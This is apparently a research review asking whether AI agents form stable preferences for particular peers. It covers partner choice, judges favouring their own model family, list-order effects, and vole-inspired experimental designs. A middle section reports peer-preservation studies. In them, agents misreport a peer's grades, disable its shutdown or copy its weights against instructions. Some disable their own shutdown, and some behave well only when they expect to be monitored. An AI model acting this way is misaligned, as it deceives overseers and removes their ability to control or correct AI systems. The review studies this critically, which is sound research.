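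These figures show how consistently the hosts chose, but not how strong their preferences were. A host had to pick somebody, and the instructions left personality as the only basis for picking, so even a very slight preference could have decided every trial. Measuring the strength of a preference would require making hosts give something up to get the partner they prefer.

The candidates were also less equal than the instructions claimed. For example, the agreeable one was "reluctant to voice disagreement even when it might be useful". A host could reasonably count that against a partner for analytical work, however capable the partner was. Hosts never chose the agreeable candidate in the 375 trials across the two studies. Wang and colleagues conclude that hosts read personality as a sign of fitness for the task. If so, the hosts did not expect the candidates to be equally useful, even though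 they were told that all were equally capable.

In the second study, with 225 trials, each host had one of the five marked personalities. Hosts chose a partner like themselves in 25 trials, or 11.1 per cent. Random choice would give 16.7 per cent, but that is a poor baseline because hosts without a personality chose far from randomly. The table compares the 25 choices with the number expected if every host had ignored its own personality and chosen as the hosts without one did.

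| Host's personality | Chose its own type (out of 45) | Expected from neutral hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 13 | 31 |
| Open | 11 | 10 |
| Neurotic | 1 | 4 |
| Extraverted | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeable | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **45** |

The shortfall is larger against this baseline, but conscientious hosts account for 18 of the 20 missing choices. They tended to say they already did the planning and needed somebody to produce ideas or catch errors. The results for agreeable and extraverted hosts are little evidence about similarity, since neutral hosts didn't favour agreeable or extraverted partners either.

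Other studies with described candidates found that agents strongly favour partners like themselves. Whether agents prefer similar or different partners may depend on what the choice is for. A host hiring for a task has a reason to look for skills it lacks, while an agent choosing somebody to talk to does not.

The hosts chose a type of partner, not a particular individual. The candidates were strangers with no track record, and because the names were shuffled, the Agent-P who was conscientious in one trial could be neurotic in the next. To check whether the help-desk agent also chooses D by type, a researcher could add a second peer with D's profile and a matching record. If the agent then divided its requests evenly between the two, the profile would explain its choices.

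### Staying with partners after poor results

Loyalty seems easier to recognise when an agent loses something by it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, report that agents with close ties kept cooperating after poor payoffs. Their simulation, CAREB-MAS, places eighteen agents in a kind of village for 30 rounds. There are two families of six, and the other six agents have no family. In each round, the software sorts the agents into communities, the agents discuss how to divide their labour among three goods, and each community pools and shares what it makes.

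Every agent rates every other agent from 1 to 5 for trust and closeness. In the main results, from the language model DeepSeek-V3, agents who rated their community highly kept contributing to it after poor payoffs, while those who gave it low ratings withdrew. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that relationships can act as a commitment.

The researchers built much of that commitment into the design. One module has each agent judge the others' actions emotionally, a second has it judge them morally, and both feed into the ratings. The opening instructions tell each agent to let its relationships guide its decisions. The researchers also set family membership and the starting ratings, and their fixed conditions include a "kinship protection floor", which presumably stops ratings between relatives from falling too far.

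The ratings also help determine who works with whom. The software links two agents with a probability of

$$p = 0.1\,(\bar{s} - 1) + \epsilon$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of their ratings of each other and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 0.3. It then forms communities from these links. Two agents who give each other a 5 are linked 55 per cent of the time on average, and two who give each other a 1 are linked 15 per cent of the time. Payoffs don't appear in the formula. A bad round can weaken a close pair's link only by first lowering their ratings, so the pair may well stay together without either agent deciding to stay.

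The outcome measure, "community match", compares an agent's skills with the goods its community needs, and the ratings in this analysis are averages over the community's members. A clear result would therefore have been evidence of commitment to a group rather than to a particular partner.

The result is not clear either. An appendix table marks the finding as supported for all three language models tested. But according to the notes under the table, only GPT-4o-mini showed a positive gap between close and weak ties after poor payoffs, of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was negative or absent for Gemini and for DeepSeek, which produced the main results. The main text is also inconsistent, since one of its tables lists the gap as "present" for DeepSeek but a later passage agrees with the appendix notes.

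For Gemini, the main text gives a gap of −0.022, which could be due to chance, but the appendix gives −0.038, which is statistically significant and would mean that agents with close ties did worse. Several figures for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini are also identical to three decimal places. This is very unlikely in separate simulations with different models, so somebody may have copied one model's figures into the other's column.

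The loyalty appears in at most one of the three models, and the effect there is small. Ji and colleagues ran versions without the emotional and moral modules, but the version with everything removed had no ratings, so they couldn't calculate its gap between close and weak ties. A more informative version would keep the ratings as a private record, let agents choose their own communities, and leave out the instruction to be guided by relationships.

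### Favouring one's own outputs and model family

Suppose the help-desk agent and D run on models from the same company, and the other four peers run on models from elsewhere. If language models favour models from their own company, the agent may keep asking D, and would do the same with any other agent that runs on that company's models.

Most of the evidence comes from language models that act as judges and score written answers. Early studies often counted how many times a judge preferred its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a 2026 analysis of these measures, points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and still found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families,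 but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Studies disagree on whether hiding who wrote an answer stops judges from favouring their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the apparent self-preference disappeared in blind evaluation after the researchers adjusted for quality and for how severe each judge was. Judgements shifted when identical items were labelled as the judge's own or another's. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it, and hiding who wrote each answer made little difference.

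The two results are probably compatible. The first study removed the stylistic cues that could identify a model, while the medical judges read full answers, each in its author's style. Hiding labels prevents a judge from using them to favour its own side, but it can still favour text that reads like its own.

To control for familiarity, a researcher could have an unrelated model rewrite every peer's messages in one style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a statistical control instead. It measures familiarity by the probability that the judge's own language model assigns to each answer, then tests how much of the family preference remains after accounting for familiarity. The judges in that study never score their own answers.

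An agent's claim that a message "sounds like me" would not show that it likes the message because it is familiar. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) finds that models tend to claim authorship of text they consider better, so the agent might think D's draft familiar because it already liked the draft.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how models treat other agents rather than how they score answers. They put five models into seven working situations and measured how often each one comforted, helped or protected another agent. Averaged over the situations, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often for agents of their own family, while Grok 4.3 did so less often for other Grok agents.

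In one of these situations, a procurement task, Claude could share resources with a peer, and the researchers varied the peer's label separately from its real model. Claude shared with GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent of sessions when it was labelled Opus 4.8, but with Opus 4.8 in only 15 per cent when it was labelled GPT-5.5. Claude rated the capability of both models at about 75 out of 100, so a difference in expected skill doesn't seem to explain the gap, though a difference in trust might. Claude showed almost no preference for its own model family in two of the seven situations, and its preference in a third did not reappear when Cassel and colleagues repeated the test.

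A label doesn't need to name a real model family. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents had to agree on a leader or on a peer to remove. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two peers of its choice. The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and scored how well the clusters matched the model families, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

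In the leader game with three agents from each of three families, the score was 0.08 when agents saw no labels and 0.53 when they saw true ones. With shuffled labels, the clusters matched the labels (0.35) much better than the real families (0.10). Clusters also followed labels that were just colour names, such as teal and coral. The game did not reward clustering by label, and groups with labels needed more rounds to agree and failed more often. So a shared department name might be enough to make the help-desk agent favour D.

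Shared history can strengthen favouritism without directing it at particular peers. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups distributed points over ten rounds. A separate comparison varied the length of the shared history from 0 to 20 rounds, and the history's influence grew with length before levelling off. But the agents also favoured strangers who had the same group label and no part in that history. Where a model could track individual reputations, these overrode the label.

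In the help desk, we could control for the label's effect by introducing a newcomer with D's label but none of D's past. If the agent treats the newcomer as it treats D, the label explains the treatment. If all the peers have the same label and run on the same model, as in PeerMem's main experiment, neither can explain a difference in how the agent treats them.

Sharing a model family may also have only a weak effect. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models gave in to a majority of their peers. They did so 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no stated identity and 16.4 per cent of the time when the peers belonged to the model's own family, a difference that could be due to chance.

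### Names and list order

Trivial details can decide an agent's choice more easily when the candidates are closely matched. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between two tools with equally neutral descriptions. OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the tool listed first in 80 to 97 per cent of trials, while Claude picked it in 21 per cent. Order had the largest effect when the descriptions gave agents no other reason to choose.

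Studies in which the options differ in content tend to find less position bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten possible responses, systematically rotated the order of the responses, and found that position had a negligible effect. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language-model agents that chose from a list of 48 titles favoured early positions much less than people did. But *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that models' answers drift towards the top of the list as the number of candidates grows, even when the correct answers are spread evenly.

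List order can produce behaviour that looks just like a lasting attachment. Suppose the help-desk software lists peers by most recent contact, and an agent always asks the first peer on the list. If it asked D yesterday, D will be at the top today, and the agent will ask D again. This could continue for months, then stop once somebody shuffled the list.

Speed can have the same effect. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and some never waited for a second. If D answers faster than its peers, such an agent will usually end up working with D. Experimenters can prevent this by holding all the replies and delivering them together in random order.

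For a choice between two peers, the researcher should list D first in half the trials. Suppose the agent picks D in 95 per cent of the trials where D comes first and 25 per cent of those where D comes second. The average is 60 per cent, so the agent leans towards D by 10 points more than order can explain. If it always picked the first name, the average would be 50 per cent, but the order effect might be hiding a weaker preference for D. The researcher would then need to test without a list, perhaps by offering one peer at a time for the agent to accept or decline.

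Names are harder to control because a language model's training text includes most names and companies, and the model may have associations with them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives far more than with those of competitors. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preferences changed to match the identity they had given it. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) isolates the effect of a source's name on web-search agents by swapping names while keeping the content the same.

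Swapping names is harder with a persistent peer, because the agent also uses the name to find its notes about D. If the researcher exchanged D's and F's names halfway through, the agent would retrieve the wrong notes, and its next choice would reflect both the name and those notes. The researcher can avoid this by assigning names at random before the agents first meet and repeating the whole run with different assignments. If the agent is responding to the name, it will favour whichever peer is called D in each run, but if its choices depend on its history with a particular peer, they should follow that history whatever the peer is called.

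## Does protecting a peer from shutdown show attachment to that peer?

Disobeying the people in charge to protect a peer looks like a much stronger sign of attachment than picking a favourite helper from a list, which takes an agent little effort. In 2026, several research groups reported that language-model agents do protect peers in this way. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues described the behaviour in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

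In each run, the agent worked for a fictional company and got a routine task involving another agent, such as grading its answers or clearing a server that held its weights. Doing the task properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. Nobody asked the agent to prevent this, but all eight models sometimes tried to, by misreporting results, interfering with the shutdown or attempting to save the weights.

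The agent also received a description of its past dealings with the peer. Depending on the version, it found this description in a company file, in both the file and its instructions, or in a stored memory that it retrieved. The stored memories, given in the supplement to the same team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describe 47 rounds of economic games over four weeks. In one of these games, the trust game, one player sends part of its money to the other, the amount triples, and the recipient returns a share.

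| | Good history | Mixed history | Bad history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust score, out of 10 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of its money the peer sent | 80–90% | 40–60% | 10–20% |
| Share of the tripled amount the peer returned | 60–70% | 30–40% | 5–15% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma rounds in which both cooperated | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The researchers chose games because games are unrelated to the agent's job. This makes it less likely that an agent protects the peer because it expects to need the peer's help, which is the first explanation to rule out.

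The history also isn't part of the task-necessary model, because an agent can grade a set of answers without knowing how generous their author was in a game last month. If the history changes how the agent treats the peer, the agent has a peer model that its task doesn't require. But the experimenters supplied the history, so the experiment can't show whether agents would collect it themselves.

### How much did the history matter?

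Potter and colleagues report that agents protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 per cent, and protected some peers they recognised as uncooperative. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports the most quoted figure, which is that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with a good history in 99.7 per cent of trials.

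The matching figure for a hostile peer is much less certain. A Russian news report, Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, gives about 15 per cent for a peer that the model did not regard as a partner, which might mean a hostile peer or one with a mixed history. Other websites give about 35 per cent. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

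A separate team has since repeated the tests on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and history. The effect went in the same direction as before in most tasks. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, their results also differed from those they had published. Google may have altered the model in the meantime. We therefore shouldn't treat the 99.7 per cent figure as a stable property even of Gemini 3 Flash.

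The replication also tested five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. The smaller models tended to protect peers more, though protection did not decrease steadily with size. The effect of history appeared only intermittently, which is a problem for any explanation based on relationships, because an agent that protects good and bad peers about equally is not responding to how they treated it.

The rates for different kinds of protection also can't be compared directly. For misreported results, the researchers subtracted a baseline. If an agent passes a failing peer in 30 per cent of runs when failure means shutdown, and in 20 per cent when the company's rules don't mention shutdown, its score is 10 points, because the other 20 could be ordinary leniency or poor marking. For disabled shutdowns and saved weights, they counted every case and tested whether the rate was above zero. This can show that the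 behaviour occurs, but some of those cases could have nothing to do with the peer.

### A good peer or a good relationship?

Comparing the histories shows that a description of past dealings can change what an agent does. But from the good history, the agent learns both that the peer has treated it well and that the peer is fair and generous. An agent might protect a fair and generous peer without being attached to it, just as a manager might argue against dismissing an employee with excellent references without ever having met them.

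To separate the two, an experiment could keep the peer's good record but change it to describe games with a third agent. If the agent protected the peer just as often, it would be responding to the peer's reputation. If it protected the peer less often, it would matter to the agent that the peer had treated it well, and not just another agent. The same distinction came up with PeerMem's records.

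The records also include some interpretation of the peer's behavior. In the good record, the agent reads that its peer "values fairness and long-term relationship over short-term exploitation". It would be more impressive if an agent reached that conclusion from the moves alone.

In one part of the follow-up, the researchers replaced the games with a record of four weeks of conversation about weather, travel, languages and astronomy, with no trust score or judgement of the peer's conduct. If an agent protected its conversation partner as often as it protected a peer with a good history, contact alone might be enough to lead to protection. The researchers would still need to test a stranger for comparison, because an agent might protect any peer that often.

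None of these games or conversations took place. This matters less than it would with people, because an agent that keeps its memories as text can't tell a true record from an invented one with the same words. But the experimenters skipped the process by which an agent writes a record of its own interactions. An agent that had played 47 rounds might have noted only two of them, or written mostly about the scoring rules. We don't know whether ordinary dealings between agents would produce anything like a page of praise with a score of 9.5 at the top.

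In the tasks where the peer's weights were at risk, the weight file dated from 2024, but the games supposedly took place in early 2026, so the file could not contain anything about them. On Chalmers's view, which ties an AI's identity to its thread of memory, an agent that rescued this file would not have rescued the partner it had played with. The agent may not have considered this, and people also save things that belonged to a friend. Still, the file's date makes the rescue weaker evidence of concern for that particular partner.

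### Putting a human in the peer's place

The replication also tested whether this was loyalty among AI systems. For four models, the researchers kept the same described history but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The agents clearly registered the change, since a separate language model that read only their reports identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8 per cent of cases.

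The rate of protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI peer. This makes special solidarity with other AI systems less likely, though it doesn't prove that the two rates are equal. With 50 runs for each peer and rates near one half, the uncertainty in a single comparison is about 20 percentage points either way, so a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. The stakes also differed, since the human faced losing a job and the AI faced being shut down.

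This result is not evidence against attachment to an individual. A person can be equally loyal to a colleague and a dog and still be attached to each. The swap changed the kind of partner but kept the relationship the same, so it tested whether the kind of partner matters. To test whether the individual matters, we would have to keep the kind of partner the same and change the relationship.

### The authors' follow-up

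The instructions in the original tasks left some room for interpretation. An agent told to clear a server might have assumed that a careful employee would keep a copy of anything important. In the follow-up, the researchers removed this ambiguity either by adding a clause to the company's rules, for example that nobody needed the files any more, or by having the user's message explicitly forbid the unwanted behaviour. According to the follow-up's full title, models resist the shutdown of other models "in defiance of user instructions", so the added wording presumably did not stop the behaviour in every case.

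The agents may have protected the peer's weights because the file seemed valuable, not because they knew the peer. To check this, the researchers replaced the weights with a customer database that was slightly larger and more recent. Both files were unnecessary under the company's rules. If agents saved the weights more often than the database, the file's apparent value would be a poor explanation. This comparison can show whether agents treat another AI differently from data, but not whether they care about this AI more than about others.

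In the forced-choice test, an agent could save either its peer's weights or a file that mattered to a human partner, Sarah Chen. The agent had the same history with Chen as with the peer, 47 rounds and a trust score of 9.5. Chen's file contained research data in one version of the test and personal documents, including visa papers, in the other two.

Unlike most of the other tests, this one makes the agent give up something, Chen's file, to protect the peer. But the two losses are hard to compare. An agent that saves the peer may have judged that deletion is worse than losing some documents, while one that saves the file may be following its training to put people first. Because the histories are identical, neither choice would show that the agent was more attached to one partner.

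In some runs the agents avoided the choice by finding a way to keep both files, and the researchers had to change the set-up to prevent this. That looks more like an attempt to avoid any loss than like devotion to the peer. But in one run Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an important company archive, so the agents were not reluctant to destroy things in general.

By default, the peer also appears to be the same model as the agent. For example, a Gemini agent's peer is called "Gemini Agent 2", so protecting it could be a form of self-preference. The follow-up includes peers from other companies, an open-source peer and an invented "Alpha Agent" to check whether agents protect a peer only when it shares their model family's name.

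### Why might an agent protect a peer?

The researchers do not claim to have found attachment. They call the behaviour "a real and measurable phenomenon" (Fortune, 2026), but this describes only what agents do. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Potter says, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". Song told Kahn that the team doesn't know why the behaviour happens. Their paper's possible explanations include role-play, patterns copied from training data, an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a real motive to preserve others.

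Misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain why at least one model, Kimi K2.5, protected its peers. The replication team had a language model classify Kimi's written reasoning in runs where it protected a peer. In 99 per cent of these runs, Kimi noted that its action conflicted with the instructions and gave a reason for it anyway. The stated reason may not be the real cause, but Kimi had evidently understood the instructions.

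A general aversion to harm explains much of this protective behavior. It would lead agents to protect bad peers as well as good ones, and humans as well as AI systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more regard for another model when that model expressed more distress, had more parameters or required less sacrifice to help. Any peer could have these features, with or without a shared past. They call this regard "apparent" because the same actions could have other causes.

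Aversion to harm doesn't by itself explain why a good history increases protection. We would have to add that agents think it worse to harm somebody who has behaved well. That is a common human view, and a model could easily have picked it up from human writing. With this addition, the explanation fits the main results without any attachment to an individual. (Haiku also mentioned its trusted relationship with the peer, but the experimenters had just supplied it with one.)

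If safety training taught models to apply the idea of harm too broadly, we might expect protection to increase as that training proceeds. The replication team tested this in OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The rates of four kinds of protective behaviour added up to 16.3 points after the first stage of training as an assistant, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 in the final model. The total barely changed, although the mix of behaviours did. This doesn't rule out safety training as a cause, because the first stage may already have included some, and the model before that stage couldn't use the tools the test requires.

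Agents may also be imitating human loyalty. Fiction and journalism contain many stories of people who risk something for a partner, and a prompt that describes trust and then threatens the partner is a fairly strong cue to do the same. The best evidence for this comes from trials in which the agent itself faced shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with a peer and 1 per cent without one. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a separate experiment in which a peer's presence raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

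Attachment could explain this only indirectly, if the agent wanted to survive for the peer's sake. Gemini 3 Flash once reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". But it seems at least as likely that mentioning a partner makes a dull administrative task read like a story about survival, which the model then continues. Yang found that models varied, with some overriding the shutdown, some refusing on principle and some complying fully.

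An agent can have a relational preference even if it acquired that preference by imitation. For example, an agent that had learned from novels to stand by one old partner, and did so reliably, would have one. But the agents in these experiments may be imitating loyalty to whoever the prompt describes as a trusted partner, which would not be a preference for a particular peer.

Critics quoted by Axios suggest that the models recognised a simulation. One clue was the company's name, OpenBrain. Another was a small error in the good history, which gives 14 cooperative rounds out of 15 as 95 per cent instead of 93. In the follow-up, the researchers therefore used the names of real AI companies, removed a passage that encouraged agents to plan and persist, and ran two models in ordinary commercial agent software.

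Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently saved the peer's weights in that software. In 16 of the 400 runs with it, agents found that the weight file was almost all zeros, and in two of those they also found the script that disguised it. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour as a result. Agents may suspect a test without finding proof, or without writing their suspicion down.

An agent that suspects it is in a test might behave unusually well, or it might play the part the scenario seems to offer, so the effect of the suspicion isn't obvious. Potter and colleagues also found models that complied when they expected monitoring and protected the peer when they didn't. A model that was sure the whole scenario was a test would have little reason to behave differently in the two cases, unless it was doing so as part of the role.

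These explanations probably don't apply equally to every model. When the replication team let models reason for longer, Gemini 3 Flash protected peers more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. If all the results had the same cause, we would expect longer reasoning to have a more consistent effect.

The agent may have been attached to the individual peer, but the results can be explained without attachment. In each run, the agent met one peer and knew it from a page of text that could equally have described any other cooperative agent. The researchers varied how the peer had behaved, whether it was human and which company had built it. They did not offer the agent an equivalent peer as a replacement, so they couldn't see whether it mattered to the agent which of the two survived.

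## What experiment would show a stable relational preference?

The closest test for attachment would be to offer an agent an equivalent replacement for its peer, but the agent could have several reasons for keeping the old peer or accepting the new one. An experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand which changes a preference must persist through to count as relational.

### Six conditions

To show a stable relational preference, the agent has to favour an individual. On the help desk, it would have to choose D over another peer of D's type. A relationship effect alone doesn't show this preference.

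The agent's preference for D must also be stronger than D's usefulness explains. The alternative peer must be as accurate as D, and the agent must have as much evidence about it, since a cautious agent has reason to pick the peer with the longer record.

A third condition is that the agent still chooses to work with D when it has to give something up to do so. The amount it gives up shows how strongly it prefers D.

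The preference should last across sessions and tasks. Within one session, the agent may choose D again just to continue the conversation already in its context. If the agent favours D only when checking refunds, it may have formed a habit for that task rather than a preference for D.

The preference should also persist when the options are relabelled or the prompt is reworded. If D's advantage disappears when the prompt calls the options X and Y instead of A and B, the agent was responding to the form of the question.

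Finally, the preference should not transfer immediately to an equivalent replacement. Suppose the company replaces D with a peer that has the same skills, manner and name but none of the shared past. If the agent knows this and immediately values the newcomer exactly as it valued D, then its preference was for the skills, manner or name. The agent may still build a new relationship with the newcomer later, as people do.

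An agent could meet most of these conditions without a relational preference. For example, an agent with a fixed liking for the name "D" might accept a worse outcome to get a peer with that name, every week and on every task.

### How biologists test pair bonds in voles

Prairie voles are small rodents that form long-term pairs, and biologists use a standard test of whether a vole prefers its partner. *Affiliation, Aggression, and Selectivity of Peer Relationships in Meadow and Prairie Voles* describes a version for same-sex companions. The researchers put a vole in the middle of a three-compartment box, with its cage-mate tethered at one end and an unfamiliar vole of the same age and sex tethered at the other. They let the untethered vole move about for three hours and measure how long it huddles with each. A vole that huddles twice as much with its cage-mate as with the stranger counts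 as having a partner preference.

Much of this design would work for agents. The experimenter decides which individuals share a history. In *Developmental Fluoxetine Exposure Alters Behavior and Neuropeptide Receptors in the Prairie Vole*, males lived with a female for 24 hours before the test, and females lived with a male for 6 hours. In *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, each female served as the partner in one session and as the stranger in another, so an unusually attractive female couldn't produce an overall partner preference. *Sex differences in the reward value of familiar mates in prairie voles* describes preference tests 24 hours and 14 days after pairing, and a choice task that used a new stranger in every session.

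But Beery, Lopez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles* that the test can't separate attraction to the partner from avoidance of strangers, because the vole makes no effort to reach its partner. They therefore made voles press a lever to open a door to another vole for one minute. Each visit took one more press than the last, so ten visits took 55 presses.

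Female prairie voles pressed a lever more to reach a familiar vole than to reach a stranger. Males pressed more for females than for males, but no more for familiar animals than for strangers. Once the door was open, though, the males spent much more of the available time huddling with familiar animals than with strangers. Female meadow voles, a related species that lives in groups in winter, pressed more for a partner than for a stranger, but no more than they pressed to open an empty chamber.

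So whom an animal stays with and whom it works for can differ. Each group had only eight voles, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the contrast within the males is clear. An experiment on agents should measure both choice and effort, and a consistent choice should still count as evidence of a preference even if the agent makes little effort for it.

The vole test has a more serious limit as a model for agents. The alternative to the partner is a stranger, so a vole that would huddle with any animal it had lived with would pass. The test can show a preference for one individual only if the alternative is also familiar.

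### Could an equivalent peer take D's place?

The last of the six conditions comes from a philosophical puzzle about love, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* treats as "the love of particular persons as such". Suppose Anna loves Ben for his wit and kindness. Most people would deny that a wittier and kinder man should therefore suit her better, or that an exact double should do just as well. They would also expect her love to outlast some of the qualities that first attracted her. *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* (2025) calls these features selectivity and constancy, and argues that a theory based on the loved one's qualities can't explain both.

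Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, argues that love responds to a value that every person has, which Kant called dignity. Unlike something with a price, Kant held, something with dignity cannot be exchanged for an equivalent. On this view, the double is no substitute for Ben even though the two men have equal value. Anna loves Ben and not everybody because she has come to see this value in him, through his particular way of talking and behaving.

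The temporal relationship theory builds on a 2003 paper by Niko Kolodny, in which he argues that the reason for love is the relationship itself. On this view, Anna values Ben as the person she shares a history with. The double has Ben's qualities but was not part of that history.

Both philosophers ask what justifies love, whereas an experiment can show only what an agent's choices depend on. Kolodny's account is easier to turn into an experiment because an experimenter can give two agents a shared history or withhold it. Velleman's account suggests a problem with measuring preferences by price, because an agent that refused to exchange D at any price would have no indifference price. The experimenter could report only that any such price exceeds the highest one offered. A person might also take a better-paid job far from a friend without thinking that the friendship was worth the difference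 in salary.

One objection is that replaceability is the wrong test for agents that can be copied. Our intuitions about doubles come from a world where nobody has met a double with all of Ben's memories. But the company could save D on Friday and start two copies on Monday, both of which remember working with the help-desk agent. If the help-desk agent were equally content with either copy, its preference would not be shallow. On Chalmers's view, both copies seem to continue D's thread of memory. Kolodny's account seems to allow the same answer, since both copies have the same history with the help-desk agent up to the moment of copying.

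This is a good objection to any test that uses a full copy. It has less force if the copy has D's weights, instructions and manner but no memory of the agent, because that copy is a stranger to the agent.

A defender of the objection could reply that for software, the configuration is the individual and the shared past is just another file. An agent might strongly favour D's configuration over every other, yet immediately accept a copy of D without its memories. It would then have a real preference for a type that happened to have only one member. The definition of a relational preference excludes this, so an experimenter should report it separately.

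### Putting a price on a peer

To measure the strength of a preference, the experimenter can make D cost more than an alternative, E, and find the price at which the agent chooses each equally often. The usual model works with the logarithm of the odds of choosing D, or log odds:

$$\ln\frac{P(D)}{1-P(D)} = a - c\,p$$

Here $p$ is the extra price of D in credits, $a$ is D's advantage when the prices are equal, and $c$ is how much each credit reduces that advantage. Log odds of 0 mean an even split, so the indifference price is $a/c$.

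Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent chooses D 80 per cent of the time at equal cost. D's advantage is then $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. If each credit lowers this advantage by 0.2, the indifference price is 1.39/0.2, or about 6.9 credits.

| Extra price of D, in credits | Log odds | Share of choices that go to D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 6.9 | 0 | 50% |
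| 10 | −0.61 | 35% |

The calculation works only if losing credits affects the agent's choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can fail. The researchers had language models choose between hotel rooms for a user in 240 pairs, fitted a similar statistical model, and divided the weight of each feature by the weight of price. They estimated that Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay HK$849 for access to the hotel club. When the prompt said that the user's company was paying, the estimate rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. Price had probably almost stopped affecting the model's choices, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero.

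The prompt's wording also changed how much a model would pay. Llama 3.3 70B would pay HK$1,874 for club access when the prompt mentioned the breakfast and evening cocktails, but HK$864 when it didn't. The descriptions of D and E should therefore be equally long and detailed. Reusens and colleagues left several small models out of their main analysis, partly because those models tended to pick whichever room came first and sometimes seemed to prefer higher prices.

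It may be better to require extra work from an agent that chooses D than to charge it credits. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task and then did the one they chose. The models usually picked the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. An agent that chooses to work with D could therefore be given a list of temperatures to convert. The tendency was stronger in more capable models, so the experimenter should first check that the agent avoids such lists when no peer is involved.

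### Separating a preference from noise

How often an agent chooses D depends on how consistently it chooses as well as on how much it values D. Suppose a second agent values D and credits as the first does but chooses less consistently, so that $a$ and $c$ are both half as large. It picks D only 67 per cent of the time at equal cost, which looks like a weaker preference. Its indifference price is still 6.9 credits, because halving both $a$ and $c$ leaves their ratio unchanged.

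Other imperfections don't cancel out as fully. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates what a language model values and how imperfectly it acts on those values at the same time. The method allows for imprecise choices, short-sighted planning, too little weight on later results, a tendency to repeat the last action, and lapses in which the choice is random. Fitting the values and imperfections together predicted new choices better than assuming that the language models acted optimally.

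For a single choice between D and E, planning drops out and the rule becomes fairly simple. With an added term for list order, it is

$$P(D) = (1-\epsilon)\,\sigma\big(a - c\,p + bR + sL\big) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log odds into a probability, and $\epsilon$ is the lapse rate. $R$ is 1 if the agent chose D last time and −1 if it chose E, so $b$ measures the tendency to repeat the last choice. $L$ is 1 if D is first on the list and −1 if E is, so $s$ measures the effect of list order.

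An agent that tends to repeat its last choice can appear to prefer a particular partner. For example, if an agent with no preference repeats its last choice 95 per cent of the time and happens to start with D, it will choose D in about 79 per cent of its next ten choices on average. To avoid mistaking repetition for preference, the experimenter can restore the agent to the same saved state before each choice, or randomly assign the partner it works with just before each choice.

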